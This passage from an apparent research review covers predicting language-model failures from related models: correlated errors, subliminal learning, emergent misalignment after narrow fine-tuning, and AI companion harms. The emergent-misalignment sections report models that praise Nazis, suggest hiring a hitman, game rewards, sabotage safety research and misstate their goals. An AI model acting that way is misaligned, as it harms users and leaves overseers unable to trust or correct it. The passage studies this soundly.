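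Later work fills in missing benchmark scores by matrix completion. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a public table of scores with 84 rows and 133 columns and found that two hidden numbers per row and column captured most of the variation. Its predictions are unreliable for a model whose abilities resemble no other model's in the table, so in practice the method has an applicability domain. *CollabEval* (2026) predicts a new model's results on individual questions from those of related models, then corrects the predictions for bias.

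An overall score doesn't show which questions a model got wrong. Two models that each score 80% may miss the same questions or entirely different ones.

### Agreement beyond accuracy

Counting how often two models give the same answer doesn't solve this, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for accuracy but counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that avoids both problems:

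$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. To find $c_{\text{obs}}$ for a question, the researchers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. They then average over all questions. If every question has $k$ options, the expected agreement is

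$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option.

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence, and give the same answer on 80% of the questions. The agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653, so $\kappa_p$ is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. If each model were right only half the time, the same 80% agreement would give a score of 0.70, because less accurate models share fewer right answers and must share more mistakes to agree as often.

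The formula assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Test writers include tempting wrong answers, so two otherwise unrelated models may choose the same one. A positive $\kappa_p$ therefore doesn't establish that two models have a common origin. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was tempting. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

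Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that models derived from one another wouldn't inflate the results. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups.

Developers often use one model to grade another, so this affects how they look for failures. Goel and colleagues found that grading models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers (41% against 51%). A related model is therefore a poor choice for finding failures it shares with the model being graded.

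### How much lineage adds

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
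| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |

The researchers then fitted a formula to predict this agreement from features of the models. On the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different base architectures would agree on about 40% of their joint mistakes. Coming from the same company adds 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture adds 7.6, so two models that share both would agree on about 54%.

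Shared lineage is therefore informative, but most of the agreement above chance occurs without it. The rise from 13% to 40% without shared lineage is about twice the further rise to 54% with it. On HELM, where the researchers couldn't compare architectures consistently, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, and pairs of accurate models agreed most often in their mistakes. The best available evidence about how a new, highly capable model will fail may come from other highly capable models, regardless of who built them.

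Some pairs of models agreed much more often than these averages. Two Llama models, one apparently built from the other to handle images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the HELM questions that both missed. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting those two, so an analyst who relied on published lineage would have treated them as unrelated.

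Companies and architectures differ in many ways at once, so these figures don't show that ancestry itself causes the shared mistakes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) came closer to testing the cause by taking base models whose fine-tuned versions had opposite reasoning biases and fine-tuning each on the other's data. Most of the resulting models kept their own base model's direction of bias. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that outside developers had fine-tuned. For these biases, at least, an analyst would learn more from knowing the base model than from knowing the fine-tuning data.

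Behaviour can also predict shared mistakes when nobody knows the lineage. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with an ordinary file-compression program. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text $x$ and $xy$ is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

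$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

Suppose each text compresses to 100 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 120 bytes, the texts have a lot in common and the distance is 0.2; if it compresses to 190 bytes, the distance is 0.9. Two texts can compress well together just because they use the same characters with similar frequency. To correct for this, the researchers scrambled each answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of each original distance that the scrambled versions didn't predict.

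They then checked whether the distances predicted shared mistakes on ten separate benchmarks. To account for tempting wrong options, they estimated chance agreement for each pair from the mistakes of the other 36 models on the same questions. Agreement beyond chance averaged 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared mistakes was −0.216. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the uncertainty was small enough to exclude zero on only four. This correlation accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in the rankings, so distance would help in choosing between reference models but not in predicting which mistakes a new model will make.

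### Subliminal learning

Lineage may matter most when a model learns from another model's output, now a common source of training data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and investigated when the effect occurs.

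In the experiment, researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love a particular animal, such as wolves, then give it a few random three-digit numbers and have it continue the sequence. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers, keep 10,000 examples, and fine-tune a *student* model on them. The student never sees the instruction about wolves. The researchers then ask the student about its favorite animal in 50 differently worded prompts, collecting 100 answers to each. In many cases the student names the teacher's animal far more often than it did before training.

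A person reading the numbers would see no reference to wolves. Nief and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained on the numbers picks up the trait from the few places where the instruction changes which number the teacher writes, and that excluding those places from training removes the effect. They also cite another explanation, that training a model to write certain numbers more often can make it write certain unrelated words more often.

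Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model. This fits the second explanation, since the accidental links between numbers and words would differ between base models. If so, knowing a model's lineage can help predict traits that inspecting its training data wouldn't reveal. For example, two companies might fine-tune their models on the same list of numbers, with only the first company's model sharing the teacher's base. Any check of the list would give both companies the same result, but the first has more reason to test for the teacher's traits.

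A shared base model isn't enough for a preference to pass from a teacher model to a student. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The size of that addition, its *rank*, strongly affected the transfer. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1 even with LoRA.

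It also depended on the *system prompt*, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's question. The researchers told the model that it was Qwen, told it that it was ChatGPT, or left the prompt empty. The table gives the share of answers at rank 32 that contained "wolf". Before training, the share was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
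|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named wolves in nearly every answer under that prompt and almost never under the Qwen prompt. A safety tester who used only the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the student hadn't acquired the trait.

Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. Their evidence supports this for open models, but it is less clear whether the effect is fragile in commercial ones. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which fine-tuning method the service uses.

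An analyst who predicts a model's failures from those of its relatives has to know which models are related. Comparing the models' weights, the numbers they learn in training, can help to show this. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared the weights of Llama 2 with those of three documented descendants and seven independently trained models of identical design. The descendants scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336, while the seven independent models all scored below 0.00005 in absolute value. Outsiders can't make this comparison for closed models, whose weights are secret.

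### Forecasting a descendant's behaviour

Before fine-tuning a model, a developer can test it to forecast how the fine-tuned version will behave. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried this in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), using training data that people and language models had already screened for any visible connection to the trait they wanted to predict.

Their method passes the data through the unmodified parent and records its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each example at each layer of the model. It averages these lists to get one list per layer, $h$. Then, while the parent answers test questions, the method adds the average to its normal activity $a$:

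$$\tilde a = a + \alpha h$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. If the answers shift towards a trait, the researchers predict that fine-tuning on the data will produce that trait. They tested the method on Qwen3-14B with four datasets, each designed to make the model name a particular favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
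| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Searching the data for keywords and asking GPT-4o to judge their meaning found nothing in any of the four. Wang and colleagues' method predicted the right direction for three of the four, though it badly underestimated the change for Reagan. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the rate collapsed. The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who hadn't yet trained the model couldn't choose $\alpha$ by checking the outcome, so the method would probably do worse in practice.

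They also applied it to safety failures, measuring how often the model gave unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions that never mentioned safety raised the rate from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the method predicted 52.10%. Fine-tuning on instructions that did discuss safety raised it to only 41.85%, while the method predicted 47.25%. The method correctly ranked the first dataset as riskier but overestimated both increases, predicting 11.35 and 6.5 percentage points when the actual increases were 4.1 and 1.1.

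In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the New York data made Qwen3-14B name the city less often but made Qwen2.5-32B, from the same family, name it more often. This casts doubt on their claim that such hidden effects are largely independent of a model's architecture.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) predicts safety failures from other models without using lineage. It fits a formula to a table that records which models responded safely to which test prompts:

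$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the general safety of model $m$, $b_j$ is the difficulty of prompt $j$, and $a_j$ is how sharply that prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. With $a_j = 2$ and $\theta_m = 1$, the chance of a safe response is 88% for a prompt of difficulty 0 and 12% for one of difficulty 2. The formula is meant to make safety testing cheaper. Because each model has only one safety number, the formula would not capture a weakness peculiar to one model or family, which is what lineage might reveal.

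### From test errors to harms in use

These studies measured answers to test questions, but an answer causes harm only if someone acts on it. Two models might both give the wrong dose for the same medicine, but if one is used in a pharmacy and the other to write advertisements, only the first is likely to injure a patient. Most of the evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to check whether two mistakes are the same. Goel and colleagues point out that people mostly use these models for free-form text, where similarity is much harder to measure.

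Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring shows how errors shared by language models could keep an applicant from getting any interviews. Employers used the models to rank real CVs for a job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of them. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the figure doesn't measure wrongful rejection. But an applicant whom one model undervalues can't count on another employer's model to rank them correctly.

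A fine-tuned model can also lose the safeguards that made its parent safe. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples left models refusing fewer than 30% of the harmful requests in three benchmarks. By the measures in this section, such a model could still look almost identical to its parent, sharing its ancestry and most of its errors on general knowledge. The pair would be an activity cliff for refusals, because two very similar models would differ sharply in how often they refuse. A developer can also train a fault out of a descendant, or put a filter around it, without changing the rest of its behaviour. Such differences matter for any rule that lets a developer rely on a reference model's safety record.

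To test whether lineage predicts harm in use, researchers would need incident records that name the base model, the version and the safeguards. They could then check whether products built on the same base model as the one in an incident later had the same failure more often than similar products built on other models. This comparison is essential because the benchmark results suggest that unrelated models would share many of the failures anyway.

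## Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a general model for one narrow task and expect little else to change. In late 2024, researchers found that training a model to do one task badly could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*. A *misaligned* model behaves in harmful ways that its developers didn't intend, even when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. Researchers call a behaviour "emergent" if it appears in larger language models but not in smaller ones.

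Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the experiment in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for ordinary help with a program, and the answer was code with a security hole and no warning. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they expected. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. It told a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

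The researchers also used GPT-4o to score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted any remaining answer that scored below 30 for alignment as misaligned. By this measure, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for fine-tuned GPT-4.1, while fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o-mini had almost no effect.

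These rates depend heavily on the questions. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the team had selected the eight questions and that the rate was only 6% on a separate set fixed in advance. The model could also give opposite answers to the same question. Asked whom it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis and sometimes Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

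### The same code for a different purpose

To find out what in the data caused the effect, the team trained several comparison models. They trained one on secure code, and Evans put its rate of misaligned answers at around 1 or 2% at most. They trained another to comply with harmful requests, which researchers call *jailbreaking*, and it rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model refused most harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

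The most informative comparison kept the insecure code and changed only the users' messages, so that the users asked for security holes, for example for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The two datasets therefore form an activity cliff, a pair of similar items with very different effects. A similarity measure that compared only the answers would rate them as identical.

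Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention implied by the examples matters more than the code. Hiding a security hole in a beginner's program is deceptive, whereas supplying one requested for a class is helpful. An anonymous referee proposed in the paper's *Peer Review File* that the educational requests might instead act as strong cues for normal behaviour, without the model inferring any intention.

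Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later complicated this comparison in *Conditional misalignment*. They tested GPT-4.1 after training it on the educational version. When they added cues from the training prompts to the test questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes, the model gave a significant number of misaligned answers. So for GPT-4.1, the legitimate purpose had confined the harm to certain prompts instead of preventing it. The choice of test questions would have misled an analyst who had recorded this dataset as harmless.

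### What researchers expected

The team discovered the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. A model fine-tuned on insecure code gave itself a low score for alignment, and Jan Betley then asked it open-ended questions to see whether the score was accurate.

In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says that before publishing, his team asked AI researchers and safety researchers to predict the result without telling them that it was surprising. The respondents didn't expect it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* also reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect. Evans's descriptions of the survey give no figures, so they don't show how far off the predictions were.

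Evans knew of no theory that had predicted the effect either. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had predicted it.

### Earlier cases that might have warned them

The referee argued that the result shouldn't have surprised anyone. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, a narrow set of examples could plausibly switch off refusals on every subject. Researchers also already knew that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could have this effect.

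An analyst reasoning from these precedents would have correctly expected that narrow training could have broad effects, but would have predicted the wrong harm, a model that helps people with dangerous requests. Betley and colleagues made this point in their reply, and their jailbroken model supports it. The precedents were still a good reason to test fine-tuned models on subjects outside their training, and such tests would have been enough to find the effect.

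Nobody had checked for emergent misalignment in a much closer case, the models in a 2024 Anthropic paper on "sleeper agents", which behave badly only when a trigger appears. The team had adapted its coding tasks from that paper. Evans told AXRP that the effect probably wasn't hard to discover and that OpenAI could in principle have found it in the original GPT-4. He also mentioned the Bing chatbot known as Sydney as a possible earlier case, but its developers had published nothing about what caused its behaviour.

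### From a surprise to a known harm

Other teams soon reproduced the effect with other data. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues report these rates of misaligned answers from work by Chua and colleagues in 2025:

| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Bad legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Bad security advice | 14% | 51% |
| Insecure code | – | 48% |

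In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets including risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues cite misalignment rates of up to 40% from that work. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model that had never received safety training, so such training can't be the only cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether changing the pretraining text could prevent the effect, but all four of its models still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets.

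These results let researchers describe a class of risky data. Betley and colleagues wrote that every dataset reported to cause the effect either paired innocent requests with harmful answers or contained answers with bad associations. Their example of bad associations was 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o generated when instructed to be evil. As in subliminal learning, the fine-tuning data didn't include the instruction, but these sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers mainly to questions formatted like its training data.

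An analyst can now list broad misalignment as a possible harm of any new dataset in this class, as a pharmacologist could list muscle breakdown for a new statin. But it is uncertain which datasets belong to the class. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences. Of the 918 coherent answers from models trained on aesthetic preferences, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. The rate for scatological preferences was 4.5%, and neither dataset contained malicious content.

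The rate of emergent misalignment is also hard to predict. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. The paper also reports that models learned the intended task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the harm while preserving over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would be enough. If early stopping often works, the same model and data can produce different outcomes depending on how long training lasts.

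The amount of bad data also matters, but its measured effect depends on the test questions. OpenAI researchers found that insecure code caused broad misalignment only when it made up at least 75% of the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and found very few misaligned answers to the standard questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. They found more when they told the models to format their answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data. When only 20% of the examples were insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, and some misalignment appeared even at 5%.

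In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who knew about emergent misalignment and ran the standard test would have declared this model safe.

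### Models that learned to cheat

Insecure code was an artificial example, and the referee doubted that anyone would train a real product on it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers looked for the effect in conditions closer to their own training, in work that Evans described to 80,000 Hours. They gave a Claude model programming tasks and rewarded it for high scores, but it could get high scores on some tasks without doing all the work. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviours unrelated to programming. When the researchers used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

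The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, and that people wouldn't like this answer. It then told the user that its goal was to be helpful and harmless.

This finding extended the known harm to a more realistic kind of training. No one could have predicted it with certainty from earlier results, because OpenAI had seen a narrower effect when it fine-tuned models on cheating in real coding tasks. According to the *Peer Review File*, those models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

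One proposed remedy, *inoculation prompting*, resembles the educational version of the insecure-code data. Developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for instance that it may cheat on coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that this can prevent misalignment on standard questions, but they found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could still trigger misalignment, even some with the opposite meaning.

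Evans also gave the example of Anthropic's "helpful-only" models, which had some broader misalignment that the company hadn't intended or expected. AI companies use such models, which are trained to answer every request, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. The comparison with the jailbroken GPT-4o in the original experiment was wrongly reassuring, because it suggested that this training wouldn't cause much broader misalignment.

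### Features inside the model

Evans attributes emergent misalignment to a change in the assistant's character. An aligned model gives a low probability to code with a hidden flaw. Fine-tuning on such code raises that probability, and it can do so by making the assistant more malicious in general. An assistant that is malicious only about certain coding tasks would also fit the data, but such characters are rare in the text that models learn from. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* supports part of this account. It found that models can learn the bad behaviour alone, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution.

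OpenAI researchers looked for these characters inside the model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that separates the model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. People can interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it. The researchers could increase or reduce the misalignment by adjusting certain features. Those with the strongest effects included features for a "toxic persona", sarcastic advice, and descriptions of what not to do. Training on insecure code strengthened features like these, and the toxic persona feature then became active on questions unrelated to code.

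Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are lists of numbers that represent character traits. Researchers can change how misaligned a model's answers are by adding one of these vectors to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, during or after training. *From Data to Behavior* uses the same arithmetic, but the numbers it adds represent a dataset instead of a trait.

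If fine-tuning on insecure code and on bad medical advice strengthens the same internal feature, the two datasets are alike in a way that their text doesn't show. But a single feature may not describe the resulting harm well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways.

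*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the effect. A small number of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers had different lengths. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again became susceptible to repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Anyone who attributes a change in behaviour to a persona therefore has to rule out simple differences such as answer length.

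### Forecasts made before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misalignment could be predicted from the training data. The researchers wrote over 5,000 forecasting questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asked whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular failure. They built their forecasting method on weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets they hadn't used to build it.

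Their method combines four numbers in the same kind of formula as RiskLens:

$$P = \sigma(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3B + w_4b)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs, and $b$ is how often the new model shows it before fine-tuning. GPT-5 inspects the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns. A language model then uses the report to score how coherently the data push towards the failure. This score is $\gamma$, and $B$ is the highest such score for any of the 16 failures. The weights $w$ come from the earlier runs.

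| Forecasting method | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Leading language models asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Open model trained on the forecasting task | 0.68 |
| Formula with four numbers | 0.80 |

On a test set in which half the failures appeared, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The formula was right 69.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked directly, was right 48.8% of the time, even though researchers had been publishing on emergent misalignment for over a year.

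The formula also predicted better than a language model that was shown how the same data had affected weaker models. This counts against the simplest kind of prediction from similar models, although the language model may just have used the evidence badly. Almost all the weight in the formula was on $B$. For example, whether the data pushed towards any kind of misbehaviour mattered more for forecasting deception than whether they contained deception.

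The forecasts were less impressive as probabilities. Their Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.134. About 22% of the failures in the test appeared, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17. Removing suspicious examples from a real collection of training conversations usually improved answers to multiple-choice questions, which the researchers also used to measure failures, but had little clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

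### Wrong method or wrong features

One reading of emergent misalignment is that similarity failed to predict the harm. The insecure-code dataset closely resembled two others, one with secure code and one in which the user asked for the same insecure code, and neither of those caused broad misalignment in the original tests. Another reading is that similarity would have predicted the harm if the datasets had been compared on better features. Each reading is partly right, as a simplified comparison shows.

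| Training data | Code | Security holes | Ordinary request | Harm the user didn't ask for | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | yes | yes | yes | yes | to predict |
| Secure code | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Insecure code on request | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Bad medical advice | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose an analyst records only the first three features. The Jaccard similarity of insecure code is 2/3 to each of the other code datasets and 1/3 to bad medical advice, so the weighted score for misalignment is 0.2. Adding the fourth feature makes all three similarities 1/2 and raises the score only to 1/3. If the analyst uses the fourth feature alone, the score is 1. The analyst therefore has to record the right feature and also know that it matters more than the others.

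The second reading is the better explanation. Insecure code and bad medical advice both harm users in ways they didn't ask for, while the closest neighbours of insecure code do not. The model's internal features suggest why this shared property matters, since both datasets could strengthen the same persona. Prediction may not require looking at those features, though. Chen and colleagues' method reads the dataset's text without examining the model's internal activity, and it still does much better than chance.

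But nobody had singled out these features at the time when a prediction would have been useful. OpenAI's work on personas appeared in June 2025 and the paper on persona vectors in July, months after the first report of the harm. The researchers already knew which models had become misaligned and looked for what those models had in common. Chen and colleagues included $B$ because earlier work had linked emergent misalignment to a broad persona.

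Other researchers are looking for warning signs that exist before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tries to use a model's internal activity on each test question to predict how aligned its answer will be after fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares internal representations to ask whether the spread of bad behaviour is unexpected given the base model's representations. Both papers study a harm that researchers had already identified, and the 16 failures in Chen and colleagues' test were also already known. A stricter test would fix the features and their weights now, then check them against a kind of failure that nobody has yet reported.

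## AI companions compared with social media and earlier chatbots

An *AI companion* is a chatbot that people talk to as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Since 2024, several families have sued chatbot makers after teenagers who had confided in the chatbots died by suicide. Someone trying to foresee such harms could have reasoned from earlier chatbots, which date back to the 1960s, or from social media. Both comparisons are looser than those between two statins or two fine-tuned copies of one model, because the technologies differ and the harm depends on what people do over months as well as on the software.

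### What people knew before companions spread

The oldest evidence comes from ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that brief contact with the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

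*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) contrasts rule-based programs such as ELIZA with newer companions, which encourage people to see them as human by remembering what users tell them and responding to their emotions. ELIZA could do very little of this, but its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that users became attached to it, so people can evidently become attached to a chatbot without these features. His evidence was anecdotal, though, and doesn't show how common attachment was or whether it hurt anyone.

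Replika, a companion app made by Luka, provided better evidence. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) summarises two studies from 2022. In one, Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users and found that socially vulnerable people became attached to the chatbot when they felt it supported them. In the other, Laestadius and colleagues read posts about mental health on a forum for users of a companion chatbot, and concluded that emotional dependence on the chatbot could harm users.

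In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and the lack of a working age check. Luka also stopped Replika from having erotic conversations. Many users said their companions had turned cold, some described grief, and forum moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. The users' reaction looked like drug withdrawal, which is good evidence of dependence. The posts don't show how many users were dependent, since the most upset were probably the most likely to post.

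Social media had far more users and far more research, but researchers disagreed about what the research showed. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Even this small correlation doesn't show that technology use reduces well-being, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. In an experiment for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks. The participants' well-being improved slightly, but the experiment didn't include teenagers.

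A small average effect can also hide larger positive and negative effects. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Beyens and colleagues in which the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and weak or absent for the rest.

The courts haven't resolved the question either. Meta settled a suit over allegedly addictive design before a November trial, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026). Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection.

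In the worked example of the health chatbot, each reference system had a 1 or a 0 for the harm. Researchers still disagree about which number social media should have for depression in teenagers.

### Warnings and later events

In March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that people tend to find meaning in computer-generated text where there is none. That December, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues discussed human-like chatbots in more detail in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They expected language models to make new products possible, including "companionship agents". In their example, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist.

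Weidinger and colleagues reasoned from research on existing chatbots and on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show people. Studies of chatbots had found that people gave more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one, and were more willing to believe what it told them. Other research had linked recommender systems to excessive use, so chatbots might cause it too, especially if developers optimised them for the same measures of success.

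The table sets these and other warnings beside what happened later.

| Date | Warning | Later event |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Joanna Bryson: time spent on artificial relationships takes away from human ones | In 2024, a mother alleged that a chatbot had caused her son to withdraw from his family |
| March 2021 | People find meaning in generated text where there is none | In 2025, plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had driven people to delusions |
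| December 2021 | Users may trust human-like chatbots too much, for example when seeking therapy | In 2025, parents alleged that ChatGPT had given their son information about suicide methods |
| December 2021 | Chatbots may cause excessive use, as recommender systems had | By late 2025, nearly a third of American teenagers used chatbots daily, though daily use isn't necessarily excessive |
| February 2023 | Companions endanger children and emotionally fragile people | In 2024, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI died by suicide |

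A table like this makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because a general warning can match many later events and the table leaves out warnings that came to nothing. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed 21 risks in total, and nobody has worked out what share of them came true.

### The lawsuits

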